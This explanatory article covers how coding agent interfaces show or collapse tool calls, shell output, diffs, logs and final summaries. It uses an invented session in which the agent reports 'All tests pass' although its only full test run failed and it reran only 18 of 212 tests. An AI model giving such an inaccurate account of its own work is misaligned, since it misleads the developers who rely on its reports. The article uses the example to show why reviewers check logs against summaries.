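# How coding agent products show tool calls, commands and diffs to developers

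## What does a coding agent do in a session, and what records does it leave?

A coding agent is a program that uses a large language model to work on a software project. A developer types a request such as "fix the failing test", and the agent searches the project, opens files, runs commands, changes code and writes a short report of what it did. Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and GitHub's Copilot are three of the best known. *Agentic Coding in the Wild* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reports 3.2 million users in a sample of Copilot traffic from one week of June 2026.

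The designers of these products decide how much of the agent's work a developer sees. Some steps appear in full, some collapse to a line that the developer can expand, and some go only into a saved file. Whether the developer can work out afterwards what happened depends partly on those choices and partly on what the agent records.

### The loop

The language model inside an agent can only produce text, so it cannot open a file or run a test itself. Instead, it writes a structured request, a *tool call*, which names a tool (read a file, edit a file, run a shell command) and supplies the arguments. A surrounding program, which developers call the harness, carries out the call and returns the file's contents, the command's output or an error as a *tool result*.

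*Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, by OpenAI engineer Bolin (2026), describes how the harness and the model interact. The harness sends the model the developer's request, along with standing instructions and a list of tools. The model answers with either a message for the developer or a tool call. If it answers with a call, the harness runs it, appends the output to everything it sent before, and queries the model again. This repeats until the model answers without requesting a tool, and control returns to the developer. The call and its output are separate items in the data that share an identifier, so a reader can later match each result to its call.

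Anthropic's documentation for people who build on the same loop (as of November 2026) gives a small example in which Claude is asked to fix the failing tests in one file. Claude runs the tests and gets three failures. It reads the source file and the test file, edits the source, and runs the tests again. Then it writes a message with no tool call, reporting that all three tests pass.

Researchers call the whole sequence a trajectory. Luo, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory*, write it like this:

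τ = ⟨u₀, (m₁, c₁, o₁), …, (mₖ, cₖ, oₖ), m_final⟩

Here u₀ is the developer's request. Each of the k rounds contains the agent's message m, its tool call c with the arguments, and the observation o, which is the tool result. The closing message, m_final, describes the change and how the agent checked it. (A round can contain more than one call, since models sometimes request several file reads at once.)

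The notation sorts the material by origin. The developer writes u₀, and the model writes every m and c. The o terms normally come from the computer, and the model does not control their wording. Luo and colleagues point out that the messages contain intentions, assumptions and claims while the observations contain results, so a reader can compare the two to find claims that no recorded check fully supports.

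One exception to that division is a tool call that starts a *subagent*, a second agent that runs the same loop on part of the task with its own tool calls. According to Anthropic, a subagent returns only its final response to the agent that started it. In Luo and colleagues' terms, the subagent's m_final becomes an o in the main trajectory, so an o that would usually contain machine output contains a model's account of its own work. That account may be a single paragraph covering forty file reads. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a collection of almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who opted into logging, found at least one subagent in 48% of the Claude Code sessions.

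The text that the harness sends to the model grows with every round, and a model can take in only so much at once. Near the limit, the product performs *compaction*, which replaces the earlier part of the conversation with a summary. In *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) detected at least one compaction in 9.7% of roughly 4,300 Claude Code and Codex sessions. After a compaction, the model relies on the summary for the early steps when it writes its closing report.

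### An invented session

The following session is invented. One test fails in a small Python project because the function `parse_date` parses 03/04/2026 as 4 March, while the test expects 3 April. The developer asks the agent to fix the test, and the agent makes 12 tool calls.

| Call | What the agent requests | What comes back |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Search for `parse_date` | 14 matches in 6 files |
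| 2 | Search for `day_first` | 5 matches in 3 files |
| 3 | Read `tests/test_dates.py` | 240 lines |
| 4 | Read `src/dates.py` | 310 lines |
| 5 | Read `src/locales.py` | 420 lines |
| 6 | Read `pyproject.toml` | 70 lines |
| 7 | Edit `src/dates.py` | Edit applied |
| 8 | Shell: `pytest` (all tests) | 1 failed, 211 passed; exit code 1 |
| 9 | Edit `src/dates.py` | Edit applied |
| 10 | Shell: `black src` (a formatter) | Reformatted `src/api.py`, `src/export.py`, `src/report.py`; exit code 0 |
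| 11 | Shell: `pytest tests/test_dates.py` | 18 passed; exit code 0 |
| 12 | Shell: `git diff` | Changed lines in 4 files |

The agent then reports: "All tests pass".

An exit code is the number a command returns when it finishes. By convention, 0 means success and anything else means failure. A formatter changes the layout of code, such as spacing and line breaks. Git is the version-control system most projects use. A *commit* is a saved snapshot of the project with a message attached, and `git diff` lists the lines added and removed since the last commit.

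No tool result supports the agent's report that all tests pass. The only run of the whole suite, call 8, failed. After that run, the agent changed `src/dates.py` again, and the formatter rewrote three files that the agent had never opened. The run that passed covered 18 of the 212 tests. The other 194 passed at call 8 and may well still pass, because formatters seldom change what code does, but the agent never ran them again.

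When an agent uses its edit tool, the call's arguments contain the new text, so the product can display it directly. When the agent changes files through the shell, as in call 10, the call contains only a command. That command is two words long and its result is three file names, so neither shows the changed lines. Shell commands are also the most common kind of call. Baumann and colleagues put them at more than 45% of about 2 million tool calls, and edits at 14%. Their sample leans towards early adopters working in public projects, so the exact shares may differ inside companies.

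### Four records and who writes them

A developer who wants to know what happened in a coding agent session can look at the live screen, the session log, the diff or the final summary.

The product's interface code draws the live screen from the loop's events as they arrive. Bolin explained in January 2026 that the harness in Codex receives a stream of events from the model's server and republishes them in a form that a client, such as the terminal program, can use. The model wrote the messages on the screen, the tools produced the output, and the product's designers wrote the labels and decided how much space each part gets. Depending on that decision, the 12 calls above could take up a dozen lines or well over a thousand.

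The harness also writes the session log, without any decision by the model. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* (as of late November 2026) describes a plain-text file on the developer's machine that records each message, tool use and result. Zhu and colleagues, writing in June 2026, found that Claude Code and Codex both keep a log by default, with a timestamp on every event, the raw arguments of every call and the raw text of every result, but that both stored the model's private reasoning in encrypted form. A reader of these logs can see what the agent did and what results it got, but has only the messages the agent wrote along the way to explain why it took a step.

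A log still contains only what passed through the loop. In the invented session, it contains the names of the three reformatted files at call 10, but it contains the changed lines only because the agent happened to run `git diff` at the end, in call 12.

Git, or similar code inside the product, computes the diff by comparing two versions of the files, without involving the model. The diff therefore reliably shows which lines changed, but little else. In the invented session, it shows the date fix and the formatter's changes together without marking the source of each, and it omits the four file reads and the failed run.

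A *pull request* has the same gap. It is a proposal to merge a set of commits into a project, with a page where colleagues can read the diff and comment. According to *AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026), a dataset of several hundred thousand cloud sessions, the pull request holds the result, but only the log shows which files the agent read, which commands it ran and how it responded when tests failed.

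The model alone writes the last record, the final summary. Bolin notes that every turn ends with such a message, which marks the end of the loop. The loop ends because the model has stopped requesting tools, and no step Bolin describes checks a claim like "All tests pass" against the earlier exit codes. The summary may be accurate, and it is by far the quickest of the four to read, but a developer who relies on it is trusting the model's account of its own work.

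### Where the developer is

The products fall into three families, which differ mainly in where the developer is while the loop runs.

A *terminal agent*, such as Claude Code, Codex CLI or GitHub's Copilot CLI, works from the command line. It usually acts on files on the developer's own machine, and the developer can watch its output in the terminal and interrupt it. In Claude Code, as of November 2026, pressing Esc cancels the tool call in progress.

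An *editor agent* works inside a code editor, where the developer also has the files open. Examples are Copilot's agent mode in Microsoft's VS Code and Grok Build, which was called Cursor until the end of November 2026 and appears under that name in earlier documents. Bonifacic (2026), in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*, reported that the renamed product keeps its agent harness. According to AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026), the name now also covers SpaceX's terminal tool. Microsoft's *Explore Agentic Development* (as of April 2026) describes agents in VS Code as interactive and as requiring the developer's active participation.

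A *cloud agent*, such as GitHub's Copilot cloud agent or OpenAI's Codex Cloud, runs on a remote machine and can return its work as a pull request. According to GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent* (as of June 2026), Copilot's agent gets its own temporary environment, where it can explore the code, make changes on a branch and run tests. The developer doesn't need to be present. GitHub's *Managing agent sessions* (as of November 2026) gives the example of someone who starts a cloud session at a desk, closes the laptop and checks the session later from a phone.

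*Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories* (Sohail, Kurmantayev and colleagues, 2026) examined 7,581 pull requests that the Copilot cloud agent opened between August and November 2025. In 58% of them, nobody sent the agent another instruction after assigning the task. The agent's first run had a median length of about 15 minutes. Some of the developers who sent no further instructions may have followed the log as it grew, which can't be determined from the data, but they didn't have to. A developer who was away has to rely on the pull request and the saved log to understand what the agent did.

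The families overlap. Anthropic says the same loop runs behind Claude Code's terminal program, desktop app, editor extensions and web page, and that the interface determines how a person sees it. A Copilot session can begin in the cloud and finish in a terminal. The same work can therefore look quite different depending on which interface the developer uses.

Studies also define "session" differently, which affects any comparison of their numbers. Studies of terminal and editor agents usually count a whole conversation as one session. In the cloud data of Richards and colleagues, a session is a single run of the agent, so a follow-up request starts a new one.

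The invented session is close to typical in length if a session is counted as a whole conversation. Liu and colleagues found a median of 13 tool calls per session in VS Code and Visual Studio, but a mean of 43.6, and one session in ten had more than 111. The sessions that Zhu and colleagues collected from 43 developers were longer, with a median of 25 calls and a 99th percentile of 1,438. In the invented session, four file reads return 1,040 lines for a fix of a few lines in one file. At about a hundred lines per call, a session with 1,438 calls would put more than 100,000 lines on the screen.

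## What does a terminal agent show on screen, and what does it collapse?

Claude Code, Codex CLI and Qwen Code, an open-source agent from Alibaba, all shorten command output before displaying it, and each has a key that shows more. They differ in how much they cut and in which events they always show in full.

### How much of a command's output survives

Claude Code cuts the most. Qwen's *Compact Mode Design*, which Qwen Code's developers wrote in the first half of 2026, compares the two products down to the level of source files. By its account, Claude Code summarises a tool's output in a single line by default, with the hint "(ctrl+o to expand)" next to large results. Several calls can also share one line. As of May 2026, calls that go through MCP (the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to outside services) collapse to something like "Called slack 3 times", according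 to Anthropic's *Interactive mode*. A developer who reads that line knows that the agent used Slack, but can't tell whether it searched for a message or posted one. (How much a collapsed file read should show became a dispute in February 2026, which the next section covers.)

Qwen Code, by contrast, shows tool output and the model's thinking by default, and the developer can press Ctrl+O to hide them. It still cuts long text results to 15 lines before laying them out. Before this limit was added, the interface laid out every line again at each update, so a 200-line `git log` made the terminal flicker and a 5,000-line file froze it.

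Codex CLI also limits how many lines it shows for a tool call. The maximum is 5 in the source code of *agcodex-tui 0.1.0*, a third-party program built on older Codex code and published on Docs.rs. OpenAI may have changed the number since.

For shell commands that the developer types, Codex keeps the beginning and end of the output and drops the middle. In December 2025, the contributor muyuanjin explained in *fix(tui): limit user shell output by screen lines* that this limit failed on very long lines. Codex counted the lines the command printed, so a search result of about 50,000 characters on a single line counted as one, even though it fills 500 rows on a terminal 100 columns wide. The fix wraps the text first and then counts rows. Claude Code had a similar problem when the agent wrote files consisting of one very long line. Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026) records that version 2.1.105, from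 April 2026, truncates these files on screen.

When a display shows so few lines, it matters a lot which ones it keeps. In the invented session, call 8 runs all 212 tests and one fails. The test program, pytest, prints a header, its progress through the files, the details of the failure, and finally a line with the totals. A five-line display that drops the middle of this output keeps "1 failed, 211 passed" but loses most of the failure details. One that keeps only the first five lines shows a header and some progress marks, which look much the same whether or not a test fails later.

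A display can also shorten the command itself, which can hide what it does. The model can begin a command with a comment, which the shell ignores. If the interface prints only that first line, the developer sees "# run the tests" but not the code that follows. Claude Code had a weakness of this kind until version 2.1.113, released on 17 April 2026, which shows the full command in the transcript when a multi-line command begins with a comment. Anthropic described the change as closing a way to spoof the interface. The developer can be misled even without malice, because models often put a comment at the top of a script, and the comment may be wrong about what the script does.

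### A switch for the whole screen, or a rule in each component

The Qwen document is mainly about what happens when a developer presses Ctrl+O. Both products used that key at the time, but with different designs.

In Claude Code, a key switches the whole display between a compact prompt screen and a detailed transcript screen. The document calls this a temporary peek because every new session starts on the compact screen. Approval requests appear in a separate layer above both screens, so switching can't hide them.

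In Qwen Code the key changes a setting, `compactMode`, which the product saves and applies again in the next session. Each component of the interface reads the setting and has its own code for what to draw. The component that draws a group of tool calls collapses the group only when this condition holds (∧ means "and", ¬ means "not"):

showCompact = compactMode ∧ ¬confirming ∧ ¬error ∧ ¬shellFocused ∧ ¬userStarted

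The last four terms are exceptions, and any one of them forces the group open:

- *confirming*: a call in the group is waiting for the developer's approval.
- *error*: a call in the group has failed.
- *shellFocused*: the developer has moved the keyboard into a running command, for instance to answer a question it asks.
- *userStarted*: the developer started the command, not the agent.

Suppose the developer in the invented session has compact mode on and has allowed the agent's shell commands in advance. Calls 1 to 7 are searches, reads and one successful edit. None of the exceptions applies, so all seven collapse.

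Call 8 is the failed test run. Whether it collapses depends on what counts as an error, which the document doesn't define. If a non-zero exit code counts, the call stays open and the developer sees the failure. If only a failure of the tool itself counts, the call collapses, because the shell tool successfully ran pytest and returned its output. For a developer watching tests, the exception for errors is useful under the first reading of the variable name but hardly ever applies under the second.

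Calls 9 to 12 collapse on either reading, including the formatter and the partial test run that undermine the agent's final report. Both returned exit code 0, so a rule that depends on programs reporting errors does not apply to them.

If the developer has to approve shell commands, calls 8, 10, 11 and 12 each stay open while their approval prompts are unanswered. The *confirming* exception stops applying once the developer answers. The condition also covers a whole group, so if the agent requests four file reads at once and one fails, all four open.

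Qwen's developers considered Claude Code's separate layer for approvals more robust than their own design, which works only if somebody remembers to extend the condition whenever the product gains a new kind of interaction. But Qwen Code can keep one failed command open among forty collapsed ones, which a switch for the whole screen can't do.

According to the document, the defaults are opposite because the products' users differ. Claude Code's users are experienced and trust the tool, while Qwen Code is at an earlier stage and needs to build trust through transparency, though it might make the compact view its default later. The document includes no data on either group. Trust also seems the wrong basis for deciding some of what to show, because a developer can trust an agent completely and still need to know which tests it ran.

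The comparison is still broadly accurate for Claude Code. As of November 2026, according to Anthropic, Ctrl+O still switches between the normal prompt and the transcript. In the newer of its two display modes, a developer can now also click a single collapsed result to expand that call and its output, and click again to close it. The comparison describes Qwen Code as it was in the first half of 2026, and its defaults may have changed since.

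### Four amounts of detail in Claude Code

Claude Code also has a focus view, which shows less detail than the normal view. Anthropic introduced it in the week of 6 to 10 April 2026 and assigned it to Ctrl+O. On 15 April, version 2.1.110 moved it to its own command, `/focus`, and left Ctrl+O for the transcript. Developers who had learned the shortcut during the week or so in between had to relearn it.

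As of November 2026, a developer can choose among these views:

| View | How to reach it | What it contains | What it shows of the invented session |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Focus | `/focus` | The last prompt, one line summarising the tool calls with counts of changed lines, and the final response | The request, one line for all 12 calls, and "All tests pass" |
| Normal | Default | The agent's messages and its tool calls, with long results collapsed | The calls in short form |
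| Transcript | Ctrl+O | Detailed tool calls and results | The failed run and the names of the three reformatted files |
| Written to the terminal | Ctrl+O, then `[` | The whole conversation as ordinary text, with all tool output expanded | The same, in a form that the terminal can search |

The focus view is the riskiest of these for the invented session. The developer sees the claim that all tests pass and nothing that contradicts it. Anthropic says the counts in the summary line are for edits, so they may well leave out the three files the formatter changed through the shell. The setting also persists across sessions, unlike the transcript, so a developer who turns it on for a trivial task will still have it on for a later database migration.

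The view also affects what the model writes. Since version 2.1.101 (10 April 2026), Claude has written more self-contained summaries in focus mode, because the developer sees only the final message. This is sensible, since a message like "fixed that as well" means little to someone who hasn't seen the earlier steps. But it also makes the developer rely more on the model's own account, which may be fuller without being more accurate.

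The transcript may not show every line when it opens. *Interactive mode* lists Ctrl+E as a key that toggles "show all content" within the transcript. Another key, `v`, writes the conversation to a temporary file and opens it in the developer's text editor, which is probably the most comfortable way to read a session of several thousand lines.

### Why the terminal's own search misses the conversation

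A terminal normally keeps lines that scroll off the top of the window in the scrollback, which the terminal's search function (Cmd+F on a Mac) covers. Programs that redraw the whole window, such as the text editor vim, use a second area called the alternate screen buffer. It holds one screenful, which the program overwrites, and the overwritten text is not saved to the scrollback.

Claude Code's newer display mode, fullscreen rendering, works like vim and draws only the messages that are visible. The terminal has no copy of the rest of the conversation, so Cmd+F can't find a failed test run 300 lines further up. Search in tmux, which many developers use to manage several terminal sessions, fails for the same reason.

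Anthropic made the change because fullscreen rendering stops the flicker, keeps memory use constant in long sessions, and supports the mouse, so the developer can click a single result to expand it. The transcript has its own search to replace the terminal's. The developer presses Ctrl+O, then `/`, and types a word. Developers who prefer their own tools can press `[` to put the expanded conversation into the scrollback until they leave the transcript.

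According to Anthropic's *Fullscreen rendering*, as of September 2026, developers who first used Claude Code on or after 6 May 2026 generally start in fullscreen mode and earlier users in the classic display, unless a setting or the type of terminal changes the default. Two colleagues with the same version can therefore need different steps to find the same command, and instructions such as "scroll up and search for the error" work for only one of them.

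When a session is compacted, the model starts working from a summary of the earlier messages, but the developer can still see those messages on screen while the session stays open. As of November 2026, a developer who closes a compacted session and resumes it can scroll up only as far as a row reading "Conversation compacted". The older messages are still in a file on disk, and Anthropic suggests asking Claude to look up details there. This is convenient, but the developer then sees Claude's report of the messages instead of the original text.

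OpenAI initially decided against giving Codex an interface like Claude Code's fullscreen mode, in which the tool itself manages the display of the conversation. It added a scrollable transcript on Ctrl+T in version 0.24.0, in 2025, and then tried such an interface. McKinney's *feat(tui): retire the tui2 experiment* ended that trial in January 2026 and kept Codex on its "terminal-native" interface, although the experiment had handled resizing and copying very well. However, Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which reproduces OpenAI's notes, mentions a fullscreen Codex by November 2026.

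A document in the Codex source, *tui alternate screen*, recommends the Ctrl+T transcript as a way to review history in fullscreen mode, and concedes that it is less seamless than ordinary scrollback. OpenAI's *Codex CLI features* (as of May 2026) goes further and promises that Codex "always surfaces a transcript of its actions". For a while the Ctrl+T screen had gaps that the main screen did not:

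- It cut very long output lines off at the right edge and had no horizontal scrolling, so the rest was unreadable there, although the main screen wrapped the same lines. The contributor muyuanjin, in *fix: wrap long exec lines in transcript overlay*, corrected this in December 2025.
- It could omit calls that were still running. Codex draws related calls as one group that changes in place while they run, and the transcript included only finished groups. Chriss4123, in *fix(tui): show in-flight coalesced tool calls in transcript overlay*, added the running group in January 2026.

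Both faults are gone, but they show that a detailed view is drawn by separate code with its own bugs. A developer who opens that view has no obvious sign that something is missing.

OpenAI extended the Codex transcript in the autumn. Version 0.166.0 (29 October 2026) added search. Since version 0.167.0 (5 November), Ctrl+L clears the terminal but leaves earlier messages available through Ctrl+T. Version 0.169.0 (13 November) added an option called "Collapse turn details", which folds the finished activity under each prompt and leaves the answers visible. This resembles Claude Code's focus view, but in Codex the folded tool output stays searchable. A developer who reads "All tests pass" can search for "failed" and find call 8 without unfolding anything.

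Keyboard shortcuts differ between products. Ctrl+O reveals detail in Claude Code and toggles it in Qwen Code, but in Codex it copies the agent's latest finished response, according to OpenAI's *Slash commands in Codex CLI* (as of May 2026).

### Subagents and commands in the background

Agents can also leave a command running in the background and go on before it returns its result. The output then doesn't appear where a reader would look for it.

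In Claude Code, as of November 2026, a developer can press Ctrl+B to move a running command to the background, or ask the agent to start one there. Anthropic explains that a command that reaches its time limit usually moves to the background automatically instead of stopping. Since 4 November, a background subagent's shell command also moves there after three minutes, according to Anthropic (2026).

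When Claude Code starts a command in the background, the tool result is an identifier, and the output goes into a file that the agent can read later. If call 8 had run this way, its result would have been a task number, so expanding it would not have helped the developer much. The line "1 failed, 211 passed" would have entered the conversation only when the agent read the file.

The command `/tasks` lists the running shells and subagents. Codex has a similar command, `/ps`, which as of May 2026 shows each background command with up to three recent lines of output. That is enough to see that a build is still progressing, but not to notice a warning printed a minute earlier.

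Subagents have separate transcripts, and the main view may contain little about them. Two Claude Code releases from November 2026 give an idea of what used to be missing:

- Until 3 November, when the automatic check that approves or blocks tool calls gave no answer about a subagent's call, nothing appeared in the main view. A notice now does.
- Since 6 November, `/tasks` has had a row called "Earlier in this session", from which the developer can reopen a finished subagent even after it has left the list or Claude Code has restarted.

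The second change matters because the steps behind a subagent's final response are in its own transcript, not in the main one. As of May 2026, the `/agent` command in Codex switches to a subagent's thread. Codex starts subagents only when the developer explicitly asks for them, so the developer is less likely to overlook one.

With a subagent's transcript open in Claude Code, a developer can also type `/btw` and a question, such as which tests the subagent ran. Since version 2.1.314, the model answers from that transcript. It has no tools while answering, so it can't check anything in the project, but the developer can compare its answer with the transcript on screen.

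When developers return to the terminal after leaving the agent to work, Claude Code also shows them a recap of the session so far, in at most 400 characters. The recap appears only if the session has had at least three turns (a turn is one request and all the work that follows from it) and at least three minutes have passed since the last turn finished. The invented session has only one request, so it would not get a recap.

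## Do developers need to see which files the agent reads?

In late January 2026, Claude Code stopped listing the files it had read. It replaced the file paths with a line such as "Read 3 files (ctrl+o to expand)", and the search term with "Searched for 1 pattern". Many developers objected, and the designer of the change answered them in public.

### How the names disappeared

The change came with version 2.1.20, which Anthropic released on 27 January. Anyone relying on the release notes would probably have missed it, because that version's only entry about "collapsed read/search groups" is about the verbs changing from "Reading" to "Read" when the work finishes.

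Users complained in a GitHub issue, which had 184 reactions by the time someone published *show file in collapsed read*, an unofficial patch that restores the file names. Boris Cherny, who works on Claude Code at Anthropic, discussed the problem with users in the issue. He kept the new default but changed verbose mode, an existing option for seeing more detail, to show file paths again.

The dispute continued on 11 February, when the Hacker News user WXLCKNO submitted a post titled *Claude Code Is Being Dumbed Down*, which drew nearly 400 comments. Just under four hours later, Cherny replied that Anthropic's staff had used the new display for over a month before its release and that most users preferred it, though he admitted that it had failed some of them. He gave no figures for either group.

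Anthropic then made a partial concession. Since version 2.1.45, released on 17 February, Claude Code has shown the current file or search pattern beneath the summary line while the agent works on it. Version 2.1.47, released a day later, put search patterns in quotation marks. It also shortened this text on narrow terminals by cutting the beginning, so the file name at the end of a long path stays visible.

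When the group finishes, however, the name disappears and only the count remains. This has probably been the default ever since. In May 2026 Anthropic documented the same style of count for calls to outside services, and its release notes from 5 October to 10 November 2026 list no change to how file reads appear.

### What a developer can do with a file name

The most common argument for showing file names was that it lets developers stop a wrong search early. One commenter, replying to Cherny, said that interrupting Claude after seeing which files it had opened and adding some context had saved thousands of tokens (the units of text that models process and providers charge for).

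In a large company's code, files with "payment" or "onboarding" in their names may belong to quite different parts of the business. One chief technology officer saw the agent go to the wrong part at least once a day. The officer wanted to see the first files for about three seconds, confirm that the agent was in the right place, and move on to another session.

A count can't replace the file names here. In the invented session from earlier, the agent opens four files, including `src/dates.py`. If it had instead opened `src/billing/dates.py`, which parses dates on invoices, someone who knows the project would immediately notice the wrong folder from the file names. The summary would be "Read 4 files" in both cases.

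Several people concluded that the count was useless, and one asked Cherny what he would recommend doing with it. He had written that the display was a balance, because hiding everything would leave users unable to understand what the model was doing. He expected to hide more as models improved, but not yet. His reasoning explains why Anthropic kept a line in the display, but not why that line includes a count.

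The count does have some use. If the agent announces that it will check three files and the next line is "Read 1 file", it has probably skipped something, and "Read 90 files" for a small fix suggests that it is lost. One commenter wanted to catch skipped files, having often seen the model decide to look at several things and then not do so. With file names, the developer could also see which ones it skipped.

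File names are also useful for security. The harness sends the contents of every file the agent reads to the model, which usually runs on another company's servers. Many projects keep passwords and access keys in a file called `.env`. A developer who sees that name, rather than just "Read 3 files", has a reason to replace the keys, even though it is too late to prevent the read.

But a list of file reads may be incomplete, because an agent can also print a file with a shell command such as `cat .env`. In January and February 2026, Anthropic adjusted Claude to prefer its dedicated file tools over such commands. Anthropic says the Mac and Linux versions of Claude Code later switched to running searches through the shell, using two built-in search programs. So a developer checking what the agent looked at has to read the shell commands as well as the summary of reads.

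A file name also doesn't show how much of the file the agent read. One commenter found it extremely frustrating not to know which part Claude was reading. Later, on 9 October 2026, Claude became able to read a text file beyond the usual size limits in one call, so "Read 1 file" can now mean anything from a few lines to a very large file in full.

All these uses depend on a developer who knows the project and is watching the screen, and they have little to do with whether the agent's work is correct. File names help the developer notice a search in the wrong place. In the invented session, though, all four names would look reasonable, and the developer would need the test output to discover that the agent's report of all tests passing is false.

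### Is the list of files really too long?

Cherny's main argument for the change was the volume of output. He wrote that when Claude Code first came out, its model could work unattended for less than 30 seconds before going wrong. By February 2026 it often ran for minutes or hours, and sometimes for days. Each session therefore contained many more tool calls, and users often told Anthropic that the output was overwhelming.

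He added that terminals are poorly suited to displaying so much because they have one font size and limited space, and some draw text very slowly. Anthropic wanted the default view to emphasize what matters, such as file edits, and to let developers see more detail with a keystroke.

Figures from the studies of agent sessions allow a rough check. In Baumann and colleagues' sample, shell commands and edits leave at most 41% of tool calls for file reads, searches and everything else. If each of those calls gets one line, the number of lines depends on the length of the session:

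| Tool calls in the session | Where the figure comes from | Lines for reads, searches and other calls, at most |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 13 | Median in VS Code and Visual Studio (Liu and colleagues) | 5 |
| 111 | One session in ten is longer (Liu and colleagues) | 46 |
| 1,438 | 99th percentile among 43 developers (Zhu and colleagues) | 590 |

The three studies cover different products and users, so these numbers are only approximate, but they suggest that file names are a small burden in an ordinary session. Five lines are easy to skip, and 46 fill about one terminal window. In the very long sessions that Cherny describes, however, hundreds of lines of file names would push the edits and test results off the screen.

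Much of the disagreement comes from treating file names and file contents as the same kind of detail. The names of the four files in the invented session fit on one or two lines, but the files contain 1,040 lines, which hardly anyone wants on screen by default.

The unofficial patch uses that difference by keeping Anthropic's collapsed line and adding the file names in brackets, as in "Read 3 files (src/foo.ts, src/bar.ts, src/baz.ts)". This usually takes no extra lines. According to the patch's documentation, Claude Code already displays the names while the agent is reading, then discards them when the line collapses. The volume of output is therefore a weak reason to leave them out.

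When the agent has read more than three files, though, the patch shows only the last file's name and the number of others. For the invented session, it would show `pyproject.toml` and "+ 3 more". That is the project's configuration file, the least informative of the four, and `src/dates.py`, where the bug is, would be hidden again. The first file's name would be more useful to someone who wants to check where the agent started.

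A patch is also a fragile substitute for a setting. Claude Code's published code has shortened variable names, so the patch finds the right component by searching for three pieces of text that occur together only there. An update that changes any of them could break the patch.

One commenter wanted even less on screen, asking for an option to hide all the code that Claude writes and uses and leave only summaries, plans, decisions and questions. No single default would suit both that person and the technology officer. Many people in the discussion asked for a setting that controls only file names.

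### Why verbose mode did not satisfy the critics

Cherny answered these requests by saying the setting already existed. Verbose mode now showed file paths without the model's thinking or other extra output, and Ctrl+O showed even more. He preferred reusing an existing option to adding a very specific one.

Many users had evidently not understood this, partly because of the option's name. "Verbose" suggests a lot of output, so people who wanted one more piece of information assumed that the option wasn't for them. One developer suggested that Anthropic should have renamed it, because users look up what a new button does but don't expect an old one to behave differently. Another, replying to Cherny, asked for a temporary on-screen hint explaining how to get the file names back.

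The new verbose mode also differed from what Cherny promised, at least at first. He acknowledged that it still included full subagent output, which the next day's release was supposed to remove. On 19 February, Anthropic fixed a bug that had kept the display of the model's thinking from updating when a user switched verbose mode on or off. So the mode still seems to have affected how thinking appeared a week after Cherny had said it left thinking out.

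The user skywhopper raised the opposite problem, that when Anthropic turned verbose mode into a way to see file names, it took the mode away from people who wanted to see everything. Those people had to use the transcript on Ctrl+O. One of them reported that the transcript showed details for only the last four messages and hid the rest behind Ctrl+E. Cherny explained that it used to show all messages, which made slow terminals stutter, and offered to raise the number to between 10 and 20.

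A developer scrolling back through a session can see which files the agent read if the normal view lists their names. If it shows only a count, the developer has to notice that something may be wrong, open the transcript and find the right place in it.

The name became more confusing in April. Version 2.1.108 added a "verbose" label to the transcript that Ctrl+O opens, and the notes for version 2.1.110 call that screen the "verbose transcript". Anthropic was now using "verbose" for both a setting and a screen, which show different amounts of detail.

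### A collapsed line through a screen reader

The strongest objection came from a blind or visually impaired developer who uses a screen reader, a program that reads on-screen text aloud. The developer heads technology at an accessibility company.

Cherny's design assumes that a user can glance at a short line and expand it if it looks interesting. A sighted user can skim the expanded text, but a screen reader speaks it line by line. The old display of paths and search patterns gave this developer a useful amount of detail without that extra listening. After the change, the developer had to choose between hearing no information and hearing all of it.

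Cherny replied that Anthropic took accessibility seriously and recommended verbose mode. The developer asked whether a screen reader would then read out only the file paths or other text too, since more text was usually a disadvantage. According to Cherny, verbose mode still included subagent output that day. The developer also asked whether anyone on the team used a screen reader, which was a reasonable question because Anthropic had tested the design mainly on its own staff.

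Fewer lines save a listener time, perhaps more than they save a sighted reader. But "Read 3 files" still takes time to hear and leaves out the paths, which the listener needs. A short path would take only a little longer to hear.

Switching products would not easily have solved the problem. Another comment in the discussion described Codex as repeatedly reading the same text aloud, along with symbols and decorative parts of the window. Claude Code had similar but slightly milder problems.

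Anthropic has since added some accessibility features. By October 2026, Claude Code had an `axScreenReader` setting, and its VS Code extension had spoken announcements, for instance when a message is queued. The announcements tell a developer the program's state, but not which files the agent has opened.

### The same display as a bug and as a feature

At almost the same time, the editor agent Cursor stopped showing the names of files it had read. In version 2.3.18, built on 1 January 2026, the chat showed "Reading" and the file name while the agent was reading a file, but only "Read" once it had finished. A user reported this on Cursor's forum in *In 2.3 the "Read" tool calls are missing filename in chat*. The person who replied agreed that it looked like an update had broken the display and promised to pass the problem to the team to fix.

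Claude Code has behaved in nearly the same way since 17 February, showing a file's name during the read and removing it afterwards. Anthropic listed this as an improvement because the previous version had shown no name. A developer who looks a minute later sees no file name in either product, though Claude Code does show the number of files.

Subagents can hide file reads in an editor too. On 16 October 2026, Anthropic changed Claude Code's VS Code extension so that subagents started from the main conversation always run in the background. Three days later, it stopped showing every step of a background subagent in the chat and showed one status line instead. Developers now have to open a subagent's full transcript through `/tasks` to see which files it read.

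Among the other terminal agents, Codex CLI groups related calls, as Claude Code does. Qwen Code hid the details of a successful read only in its compact mode, at least in the first half of 2026.

Developers are often elsewhere while a cloud agent works, so showing them which files it reads is much less useful for stopping a wrong search. A list of those files would still help a reviewer check afterwards whether the agent ever opened the code that calls the function it changed. The diff doesn't show this, so the reviewer has to look in the session log.

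## How do agents inside code editors present the same steps?

An editor agent has the same tool calls to show as a terminal agent, but its chat panel shares a window with the project's files, a terminal and a list of changes. The panel can show less if the developer can find the rest nearby. This works for most of the invented session with GitHub's Copilot in VS Code, but the default display makes the two most important steps easy to miss.

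### Tool calls in the chat panel

VS Code collapses finished steps by default. Microsoft's *Visual Studio Code 1.145*, dated 4 November 2026, announced a choice between concise and detailed chats. Releasebot's *Visual Studio Code Updates & Release Notes* (2026) reproduces the full description of this experimental menu, which has three modes:

- *Compact*, the default, previews tool calls while they run and then collapses each completed group to a summary row.
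- *Verbose* keeps the calls expanded and lets a long group take up as much room as it needs.
- *Conversation* puts the model's reasoning and tool calls into collapsed sections between blocks of the agent's text.

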